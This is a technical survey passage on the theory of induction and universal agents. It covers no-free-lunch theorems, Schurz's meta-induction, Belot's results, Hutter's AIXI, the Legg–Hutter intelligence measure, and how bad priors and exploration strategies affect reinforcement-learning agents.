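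The user still has to justify the model. Here Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who deny that all induction needs a single premise about the uniformity of nature. Elliott Sober argued that Hume made a logical error in concluding that, because every inductive inference needs some assumption, there must be one assumption they all need. A doctor and an astronomer may rely on different ones. People can argue about a particular assumption and test it, which makes justification more manageable in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not end the regress.

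The division into algorithm and model also fits some learners badly. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its bias comes largely from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that there is no clean line between algorithm and model in deep learning.

In 2026 Sterkenburg still presented the need for restrictive assumptions as a basic lesson of machine learning, alongside the common Bayesian view that no prior is universal. He noted that free lunches exist when the standard of success is weak enough.

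### Choosing learners by their record

Wolpert finds that the theorem also applies to an agent that records how various learners did on past problems and uses whichever did best, so experience does not supply the missing assumption. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each write a search program for every problem they meet. Smith's programs have won most of the past contests. Predicting the next winner is a supervised learning problem in which each input is a whole search problem and its label is the winner. Under a uniform average, predicting that Smith will keep winning does no better than predicting that Jones will start to win, even if Jones's programs search at random.

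Schurz thinks that a method's track record can nevertheless justify choosing it. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends what he calls meta-induction, which combines the predictions of the available methods according to their past success. Meta-induction has a guaranteed limit on its regret, meaning how much worse it predicts than the best of those methods. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, so it requires no assumptions about nature.

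The simplest version imitates whichever method has made the fewest errors so far. Suppose the methods are "always 1" and "always 0", and the imitator follows "always 1" when they are tied. Over the eight histories of three bits, the imitator and "always 1" each make 12 errors in total, as the theorem requires, but their errors are distributed differently. On 000 the imitator makes one error and "always 1" makes three, which offsets the one extra error the imitator makes on each of 010 and 011. On the other five histories they make the same number of errors.

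Imitating the leader can fail badly when the lead keeps changing. On the sequence 010101…, the imitator is wrong every time, while the two methods it imitates are each right half the time. Schurz therefore relies on weighted averages of the methods' predictions. If the error of a prediction is its distance from the outcome, a suitable weighting of k methods over n rounds keeps the total error within √(n·ln k / 2) of the best method's total. For ten methods and a million rounds, this is about 1,070, or about a thousandth per round. As Sterkenburg notes, such bounds come from research on prediction with expert advice, as does the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures.

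Schurz then argues that methods that extrapolate past regularities have so far predicted better than their rivals, so meta-induction gives them most of the weight. He holds that this is not circular, because the argument for meta-induction did not rely on induction.

Wolpert remarked in 2020 that his theorems compare averages and leave out how the errors of two learners vary together. One learner may sometimes beat another by more than the other ever beats it, and he speculated that such differences might one day justify cross-validation. In his 2023 reply to Schurz, he treated meta-induction as a free lunch of this kind, which the theorems allow.

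The guarantee is real but weaker than what Hume asked for. It compares total performance, so it holds equally well in a world where every method fails. It also gives no reason to expect the method with the best record to be right tomorrow, because under the uniform measure that method has a 1/2 chance of being right, like any other. The guarantee covers only the methods on the agent's list, and by Putnam's argument no program can make that list complete.

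### Results that need no average

Much of the dispute concerns the uniform average, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker theorem that does not use it. Under this theorem, every learner that takes only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. A textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David applies to learners that see at most half of the inputs. For each such learner, there is a data source on which its expected error exceeds 1/4 while another learner makes no errors.

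In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) goes further by comparing the range of cases in which a learner succeeds with the range in which it fails. His learners watch an infinite binary sequence and guess each bit before it appears. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

Every learner succeeds on only countably many infinite sequences of bits. If all its guesses after the first n bits are right, those n bits and its rule determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite beginning therefore gives exactly one such sequence, and there are only countably many finite beginnings. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, so the learner fails on uncountably many of them.

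Belot also proves in two ways that there is no best learner. First, every learner has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess and so succeeds on none of the same sequences. Second, every learner can be improved to succeed on any list of further sequences. The new learner follows the old one until it makes a mistake, then guesses according to the first listed sequence that fits the data, and switches back after the next mistake. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes, the new learner does too, so it succeeds wherever the old one did and on every listed sequence. Both constructions also work for computable learners, though the second requires that a program can generate the list.

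This second result conflicts with the slogan that all learners are equivalent. By Belot's standard, some learners are strictly better than others, and a learner can improve in some situations without doing worse in others, though further improvement is always possible.

A weaker standard lets a learner make infinitely many mistakes, provided their share of all guesses falls to zero. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting no longer distinguishes the successes from the failures. Belot instead uses topology, and proves that each learner's successes form a meagre set. If two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite block of bits, a set is meagre when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the resulting sequence out of it. Against a given learner, the second player can use every turn to add bits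 that the learner guesses wrongly until at least half of all its guesses so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes never falls to zero.

If the learner is computable, so is the second player's strategy. Belot uses this to prove a similar result for computable sequences, where the sets of successes and failures are both countable.

He extends the results to agents that assign probabilities to data from a random source. The strictest of his three standards requires the agent's probabilities for every event, including events in the infinite future, to approach the true ones. The rule of succession fails this test for every biased coin. Its probability for the next toss approaches the true one, but if the coin's bias is 0.3, it gives zero probability to the share of ones settling at exactly 0.3, which is certain to happen. A looser standard requires only accurate probabilities for the next bit,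 and the loosest allows exceptions that become ever rarer. Under all three, the sources on which a given agent succeeds form a meagre set.

The evil twin of such an agent gives probability 0.9 to whichever bit the agent considers less likely. Their probabilities for a 1 always differ by at least 0.4, so whatever the source, at every step at least one of them is off from the true probability by 0.2 or more.

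Under the strictest standard, an agent can always mix a list of sources into its prior and still learn everything it could learn before, but this can fail under the middle standard. Belot cites an example by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter in which an agent learns a source, but any mixture of its prior with a certain other prior learns that source only up to occasional errors, which never stop even though the regret relative to the old prior stays bounded.

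Belot concludes that for any method failure is "incomparably more common" than success. This avoids a uniform average, but it relies on another way of measuring size, and a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, the sequences in which the share of ones settles at 1/2 form a meagre set, because the second player can on each turn add ones until they make up three quarters of the sequence so far. Yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Every prior gives probability 1 to some meagre set, so an agent can accept all of Belot's theorems and still assign probability 1 to its own success.

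## Universal agents and a measure that scores them from the first step, 2000–2007

Most of the learners described so far only make predictions, which don't affect the data they receive, but an agent's actions partly determine what it observes. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to such agents in 2000, and he and Shane Legg later used this extended theory to define intelligence.

In each cycle of Hutter's setting, an agent sends an action to an environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action. The theory describes agents only by what they do, so two agents with the same policy count as the same agent. An environment is a rule that gives the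 probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, the player can do better by watching the results and switching to zero or two if they warrant it. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so a designer can set it any task by choosing what the environment rewards.

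### AIXI

An agent that knew its environment could calculate the best policy, at least over a limited number of cycles. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced the unknown environment with a universal mixture. He called the resulting agent AIXI, after the Greek letter ξ (xi) that denotes the mixture, and gave a fuller account in a 2005 book.

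AIXI compares policies p by the sum

Σ_q 2^-ℓ(q) · V(p, q)

Here q runs over all programs that, given the agent's past actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards in its history. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the reward that policy p would collect from q between now and some last cycle. AIXI finds the policy with the highest sum, takes that policy's next action, and repeats the calculation when the next observation and reward arrive.

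A class of two environments shows how this works. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B always gives 1 in one environment, which has weight 1/4, and always gives 0 in the other, which has weight 3/4. With one press left, the agent should choose A, since B gives only 0.25 on average. With four presses left, pressing A every time gives a total of 2. If the agent presses B first, it either gets 1 and keeps pressing B for a total of 4, or gets 0 and switches to A for a total of 1.5. The average is 2.125, so the agent tries B. It needs no separate instruction to explore, but whether it explores depends on the prior. If the environment in which B gives 1 had a weight of only 1/100, trying B would be worthwhile only with more than 99 presses left.

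No program can compute AIXI, for the same reasons that none can compute Solomonoff's prior. Hutter also designed a computable version that is limited to programs up to l bits long and runs each for t steps, but its computing time grows in proportion to t·2^l.

### Why acting is harder than predicting

AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, much as Solomonoff's do, but only for the actions it takes. For example, an agent that always presses button A learns nothing about what button B does. Hutter therefore found no general guarantee for AIXI's rewards comparable to the one for its predictions.

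One of his examples works like a combination lock: only one action out of a very large number earns a reward. If the combination has 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and each failure eliminates only one of them. For any policy, there is a combination that it tries last. A predictor facing a fixed pattern makes at most about K(μ) errors, or 20 for a pattern of similar complexity, but an acting agent's errors can grow like 2^K(μ). If the agent has already read the combination in its history, however, the true environment has a short description given that history, and the expected number of failures is small.

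In another example, the first action determines all later reward. One environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the agent starts with action 1, and nothing if it starts with action 0. A second environment does the reverse. Any agent that does not already know which environment it is in risks losing all future reward, and nothing it learns afterwards can recover it. Hutter suggested counting such a choice as one wrong decision rather than a lifetime of lost reward, because the agent had too little information to choose well. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not reduce the reward the agent loses.

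Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a more practical case, a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good before it can learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch. Animals survive the early stage of learning through reflexes, innate behaviour and, in some species, years of protection by their parents.

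### One number for every policy

In 2000 Hutter also proposed a way to rank agents. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal mixture is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI is at least as intelligent as every other policy, but many pairs of policies are unranked because each does better than the other after some histories.

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence with a single number. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn this into a formula, they had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another earns 0.2 per cycle while it explores for 80 cycles, then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first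 has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

A common solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle, but someone must then choose the factor. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment thus has its own schedule of early and late rewards. They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

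Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^-K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ of this kind. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect from it, counted from the first cycle. An environment whose shortest description is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the sum equals the agent's expected reward in the universal mixture.

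### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test the definition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random exploits no regularity, so it scores lower than any agent that is not trying to fail. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it earns a high reward only at chess, which is one environment with a small weight.

The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter place it above both the random agent and Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture. An agent whose table also covers the previous cycle scores higher, and so does one that plans two rewards ahead. They illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives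 a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives nothing at first and a reward sixteen times as large in the next cycle. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

These comparisons are informal, because nobody can compute Υ. But scores are easy to calculate for a class of two environments. In one, which Legg and Hutter use as an example, the agent receives a reward of 2^-k in cycle k if its last two actions differed. The first reward can come in cycle 3, so the total is at most 1/4. The other environment gives the same rewards when the last two actions matched.

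| Policy | Alternating pays | Repeating pays | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Always alternates | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| Earns random rewards up to cycle 10, then does what pays | 0.1255 | 0.1255 | 0.1255 | 0.1255 |
| Alternates once, then does what pays | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.236 |

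The policy in the bottom row is the best possible for this class under both sets of weights. An agent following it can identify its environment from a single reward, or the lack of one.

### Knowledge before the first step

Every policy in the table starts with an empty history, so its score includes the mistakes it makes while learning. The slow learner in the third row acts perfectly from cycle 10 onwards, but only 1/256 of the total reward is available by then, and its score barely exceeds that of the random agent.

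The agent that always alternates never learns, but with weights of 8 to 1 it scores far higher than the slow learner because it already does the right thing in the environment with the most weight. The formula depends only on the policy, so "always alternate" gets the same score whether a programmer wrote it, evolution produced it or an earlier agent learned it over many years.

Suppose someone stops the slow learner after it has discovered that alternating brings reward, and presents it as a new agent that keeps its knowledge but has an empty history. It has a different policy and therefore a different score. Researchers still disagree about which of the two scores describes its intelligence.

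Legg and Hutter discuss a similar question about children, who learn quickly but make mistakes that adults know how to avoid. They attribute solving a hard problem immediately to experience, and learning quickly to intelligence. Their formula captures only part of this distinction, because it penalises slow learning but gives the same score to an agent that knows the answer at the start as to one that discovers it instantly. The wide range of environments limits how much built-in knowledge can help, since a habit that suits one environment may fail in another, but it does not limit the benefit of knowing how to tell the environments apart.

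In the extreme case, an agent that only looks up its actions in a finite list can score almost as high as AIXI. AIXI's expected rewards add up to at most 1, so after enough cycles the reward it can still expect is as small as you like. The list gives AIXI's action for every sequence of observations and rewards that could occur before that point. With two possible inputs per cycle, a list for 40 cycles needs about two trillion entries. Each of these lists exists, but no program can produce them for every number of cycles.

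The philosopher Ned Block used a similar lookup table to object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Legg and Hutter do not care whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. This is sensible for an engineer who wants a useful machine, but it means that a high score does not show that the agent learns, since the table may contain the results of someone else's learning.

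Hutter noted in 2003 that AIXI has no sharp boundary between implementation and training, because it soon uses any knowledge that comes at the start of its history. But the measure separates them at the first cycle. Anything the agent knows by then is part of its policy and can raise its score, while any later lesson is part of the environment.

### Why simple environments count more

Legg and Hutter give several reasons for weighting environments by simplicity. One is that infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, but this does not determine which ones should get more.

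Legg and Hutter's main argument starts from how people judge answers on intelligence tests. A test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test designers therefore already treat a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this preference on average.

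Legg and Hutter conclude from another example that intelligence consists in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if it fails in a particular case. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. After twelve rounds, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

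They also distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment that has an intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. The weights depend on complexity because the agent has to judge how plausible a description of its environment is, and that plausibility does not depend on how hard it is to earn rewards there.

The argument from intelligence tests is good evidence about what people mean by intelligence, but it does not show that most environments an agent will meet are simple. A definition of intelligence does not require them to be, but anyone who uses the score to predict an agent's performance in practice must assume that they are.

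### Edmonds's objection

Legg and Hutter report an objection by Bruce Edmonds, who argued in 2006 that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They reply that neither the theorem nor its standard variants apply, because their measure does not use a uniform distribution over environments.

The two-environment example confirms that the reply is correct about the theorem. Suppose that in each cycle k, from cycle 3 onwards, a fair coin decides whether the agent receives a reward of 2^-k. Giving equal weight to every possible rule for assigning these rewards would produce the same odds. Every policy, including the four in the table, then has an expected reward of 0.125. This environment has a short program, so it is one of the terms in Legg and Hutter's sum. But it adds the same amount to every agent's score, so only the other environments can affect the ranking, and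 their influence depends on their weights.

The reply therefore avoids the theorem's premise by choosing a different prior, and the ranking is only as well justified as that prior. As in Wolpert's inner product, an agent scores well if it earns its rewards in environments with large weights. AIXI comes first because it maximises expected reward under the same mixture that the measure uses to score it. Hutter noted that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction. If the measure used another prior, an agent that planned as AIXI does, but with that prior, would come first instead.

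The prior also depends on the universal machine. Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the merits of their measure, but concede in the same paper that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. In the table, the slow learner narrowly beats the agent that always alternates when the weights are equal, but loses clearly when they are 8 to 1, which takes a difference of only three bits in the length of the two environments' descriptions. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They admitted in 2006 that it could matter a great deal for agents less complex than the machine itself. Leike and Hutter later proved a stronger result against the measure.

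Legg and Hutter knew of no other theorem of this type that might limit the intelligence of computable agents. The lookup tables rule out any upper limit below AIXI's score, since each finite table is computable. Putnam's argument still applies to the agents that use these tables. Such agents miss countless patterns in later cycles, but little of the expected reward depends on those patterns.

### A prior that also covers the agent

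AIXI's prior gives probabilities for what the environment will do in response to each action, but not for the actions themselves, which AIXI treats as free choices from outside the system. In 2003, Hutter mentioned the alternative of treating the agent's actions as uncertain too and including them in the universal prior.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop an agent of this kind. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including both the environment and the agent's own behaviour. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, and must learn about itself from experience.

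This makes the embedded agent's beliefs about itself and about the world depend on each other. AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only when the next observation and reward arrive, while the embedded agent also treats its own action as evidence. If it gives equal weight to a universe in which it and another agent both cooperate and to one in which both refuse, then once it has cooperated, it is certain that the other agent will too.

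Such links between agents follow from the preference for short programs. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated policies of this size need about 2,000 bits, while two copies of the same policy might need only 1,020. The prior then favours a universe with the copies by a factor of 2^980, so the agent expects others to resemble it before it has observed anything.

As with any Bayesian mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypothesis class contains the true universe. But the true universe now includes the agent, so the class must contain a description of the agent itself. The computable universes are not enough, because a universal agent is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues enlarge the class with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it, and prove that the enlarged class meets the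 condition.

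## When experience never corrects a bad prior, 2009–2017

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can test all of its hypotheses on every bit, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the results of pressing button A but different probabilities to the results of pressing button B. If the agent presses only A, the ratio of the hypotheses' weights stays at its prior value, even after a million presses.

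Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that if the true environment is in such an agent's hypothesis class, the reward the agent expects from its own policy approaches the reward that policy actually brings. Leike calls this on-policy convergence. It doesn't extend to policies the agent never follows, so the agent can be right about everything it sees and still miss a much better option.

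A predictor's mistakes move weight towards better hypotheses. But if an agent presses only button A, a false belief about button B causes no wrong predictions, so the belief can keep the agent from a great deal of reward without ever losing weight.

### Hibbard's two results

Legg and Hutter had warned that changing the universal machine used in their intelligence measure could change the ranking of agents. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved that without some constraint on the machine, a single environment can determine almost the whole score.

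The proof starts from an ordinary universal machine U and any environment μ. Hibbard builds a new machine that computes μ when its program is the single bit 1. If the program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs U on the rest. If the program begins with one to n zeros and then a 1, the machine never halts. The new machine can still run every program, so it is universal. But μ has a one-bit description, which gives it a weight of 1/2. With n = 10, all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048.

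An agent's score is then half its reward in μ, plus at most 1/2,048. Suppose μ is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats. Deep Blue scores very low under an ordinary machine, but here it would score close to the maximum. An agent that could learn almost anything except chess would score close to zero.

Hibbard applies the same method to AIXI. A finite table of AIXI's first n actions is enough to define an environment that gives no reward for those actions and full reward to a rival. If most of the reward comes in the first n steps, a measure whose machine gives this environment a large weight can rank the rival above an AIXI built on a different machine.

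In the version published in 2009, Hibbard also questions the preference for short programs, in a passage that reviewers had discouraged. Programs in Solomonoff induction are candidate explanations of data, and Occam's razor favours short ones. In an intelligence test, programs are the environments an agent must handle, and Hibbard argues that longer ones pose harder problems and so should perhaps count for more. Legg and Hutter's distinction between complexity and difficulty partly answers this objection, since a complex environment may be easy. If there are infinitely many environments, their weights must also eventually shrink towards zero, as Hibbard concedes in the longer paper.

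Hibbard's other result concerns a measure without a universal machine. Each environment is a finite table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for each state and action. All tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and no environment ever returns to a state it has left. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

To prove this, Hibbard pairs tables that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in both tables until it reaches that state, and it can reach it only once. Each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

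A small example shows why the ban on returning matters. Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing between two actions each time, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the environment stays in one state, an agent that repeats a rewarded action and switches after an unrewarded one averages 1/2 in the first step and 3/4 in the second. If the environment moves to a new state, the rewards there are independent of the earlier ones, so every agent averages 1/2 in both steps.

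Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly. People learn anyway, by treating new situations as similar to old ones. Under equal weights for all tables, experience of one situation gives no information about similar ones, much as past bits give no information about future bits under the uniform measure. Hibbard therefore proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, in which short programs tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions. The longer paper adds lower and upper limits on program length, so that no single environment dominates. This is a sensible choice, but it relies on what people already know about the physical world, and Hibbard acknowledges that the weights in a useful measure must be abstracted from that world.

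### The indifference prior

Hibbard's construction biases the test. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) instead changed the agent's prior and found that AIXI can perform very badly with a universal prior.

One of their examples is an AIXI that cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions. The machine behind its prior reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. In the universal prior, program bits come from fair coin tosses, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

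It is as though someone tossed a coin before each press to decide whether to swap the wires behind buttons A and B. The agent may work out afterwards that the wires were swapped, but this gives it no information about the next press. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

The shortest program on the indifference prior's machine is longer than m bits, and the theorem no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The indifference prior therefore delays learning only for a fixed time, just as a bad machine can delay a predictor's learning.

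### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction has no such time limit. It starts with any computable policy π, such as "always press A", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero permanently. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and gives ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The prior is still universal because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

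While the agent follows π, the threatening environment and ξ give every observation the same probability. Conditioning therefore never changes their shares of the total weight, which are

1/(1 + ε) for the threat and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so the value does too. If the agent leaves π, the threat contributes nothing to the expected value and ξ contributes at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it stays, π has the same expected value under the threat as under ξ. The agent therefore stays as long as that value is greater than ε.

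Suppose ε = 0.01, A gives a reward of 0.1 per press, and B would give 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ξ contain only this true description. The agent gives the threat a weight of 0.990 and the truth a weight of 0.0099. It values A at 0.1 and B at 0.0099, so it presses A. After a million presses, the weights have not changed and the agent has given up 900,000 units of reward. One press of B would have reduced the weight of the threat to zero.

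The agent reasons correctly, but its prior made the threat probable without any evidence for it. People reasonably make the same calculation when they decline to test whether a cliff edge will hold their weight.

In prediction, the length of an interpreter between two machines limits the regret. According to Leike and Hutter, running the ordinary machine on the machine behind the dogmatic prior takes an interpreter of −log2 ε bits, rounded up.

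| ε | Weight of the threat | Most the agent expects from leaving π | Interpreter length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 20 |

A predictor soon overcomes a 20-bit handicap in its prior, but an acting agent with the same handicap may follow the policy π forever unless the reward it expects falls to about a millionth of the maximum.

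Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between any proposed machine and a reference machine. They point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The requirement also would not exclude every dogmatic prior. One of the two interpreters must describe π and ε, but this takes few bits when π is "always press A" and ε is a round number. They also mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines by averaging over how easily machines simulate one another. His attempt failed because the average does not exist.

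A dogmatic prior can make an agent fail even simple tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π will average 1/3 per guess, less than it would by tossing a coin. On-policy convergence means it learns to predict which of its guesses will be wrong, but it still makes them. The exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which succeeds because a threat about the future cannot influence it.

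Leike's thesis extends the construction to smaller hypothesis classes. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy π but penalizes any departure from it, and puts nearly all the prior weight on the twins. Any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable to this if its class includes environments from which it cannot recover and its prior weights are unrestricted.

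### Scores near the minimum and the maximum

With the right dogmatic prior, AIXI can imitate any computable policy π to within any chosen margin. Because later rewards are discounted, only the first k steps matter, for some k that depends on the margin. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive expected reward after each of them because the original mixture ξ includes an environment that always gives reward 1. If the dogmatic prior's threshold ε is smaller than all these expected rewards, AIXI follows π for all k steps.

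Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about universal intelligence, each of which holds to within any margin.

- AIXI can score near the minimum. A finite table can list the first k actions of an agent that tries to earn as little as possible, and AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that table copies it.
- AIXI with an ordinary prior can score near zero if the measure uses another prior. Suppose an environment pays 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
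- Any computable policy can score near the maximum if the measure uses the dogmatic prior for that policy. "Do nothing" can therefore be almost the most intelligent policy there is.

In a 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. In 2015, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

Pareto optimality is a standard that does not require weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action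 and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

The thesis adds a prior that disables AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI. AIXItl uses a policy only if a formal proof shows that the policy does not overestimate its own reward. Leike alters the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the altered machine never finds one and gives the same outputs as the original. But such a proof for any policy would now imply that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore finds no policy it can use.

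### Stopping too soon with an ordinary prior

These priors are contrived, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no natural universal prior leads to enough exploration in the class of all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which A always gives a reward of 1/2 and B leads to a long stretch without reward.

If the agent kept trying B forever, on-policy convergence would lead it to expect almost no reward at those moments. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, and pressing A there would give a reward of 1/2, so the agent must always expect at least a fixed positive amount from its best action. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop trying B at some point. A second environment could behave identically until then and afterwards give a reward of 1 for B. Because the agent no longer tries B, it never discovers the change, and its policy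 is worth 1/2 less than the best one from then on.

Orseau called this the good enough effect. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them before it has explored everything. This seems reasonable, but it means some errors in the prior last indefinitely, even when nobody put them there on purpose.

### Making the agent explore

Researchers have therefore looked for agents that explore more than is optimal under their priors. The usual standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment in the class, the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best policy from the agent's current position. A weaker version requires this only on average over time.

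Engineers often make an agent act at random on some of its steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* why this is not enough in general. If the chance of a random action at step t is 1/t, the agent may miss features of its environment that appear less and less often. Isolated random actions also rarely produce the long sequences that some rewards require. Suppose a reward requires pressing B 20 times in a row, and the agent presses B by chance 5% of the time. Each attempt succeeds with probability about 10^-26.

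Leike shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for as long as its planning horizon, the period that contains almost all the reward it cares about. This is because an environment may open a new path at any time, and the path may be long. The agent can't explore thoroughly for a while and then stop for good, because the right moment to stop depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know.

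Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and choose actions for their expected information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about which environment is the true one. They learn what would happen under policies they do not follow, which AIXI may never do. Tor Lattimore combined such an agent with AIXI in BayesExp, which explores whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold, follows AIXI otherwise, and lowers the threshold over time. BayesExp meets the weaker standard if its planning horizon does not grow too fast.

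Under the dogmatic prior from the example, the agent is already 99% certain what pressing B would do, so settling the question has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. BayesExp presses B once its threshold falls below that, even though it assigns a 99% probability to losing all future reward as a result. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

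Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, explores by chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a planning horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the example, it draws the true environment about one time in a hundred, presses B and discovers that the threat was empty. Leike proves that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value goes to zero in every environment in a countable class, including environments with random outcomes. The gap need not go to zero in every run, because the agent may keep making rare explorations that lower its value.

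Thompson sampling can also waste effort on small improvements. In Leike's example, one button is almost always good enough, and one of many others is slightly better. Suppose the first button gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 presses, an agent that stays with the first button gets 1 unit less reward than an agent that knows which button is best. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless buttons before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 units.

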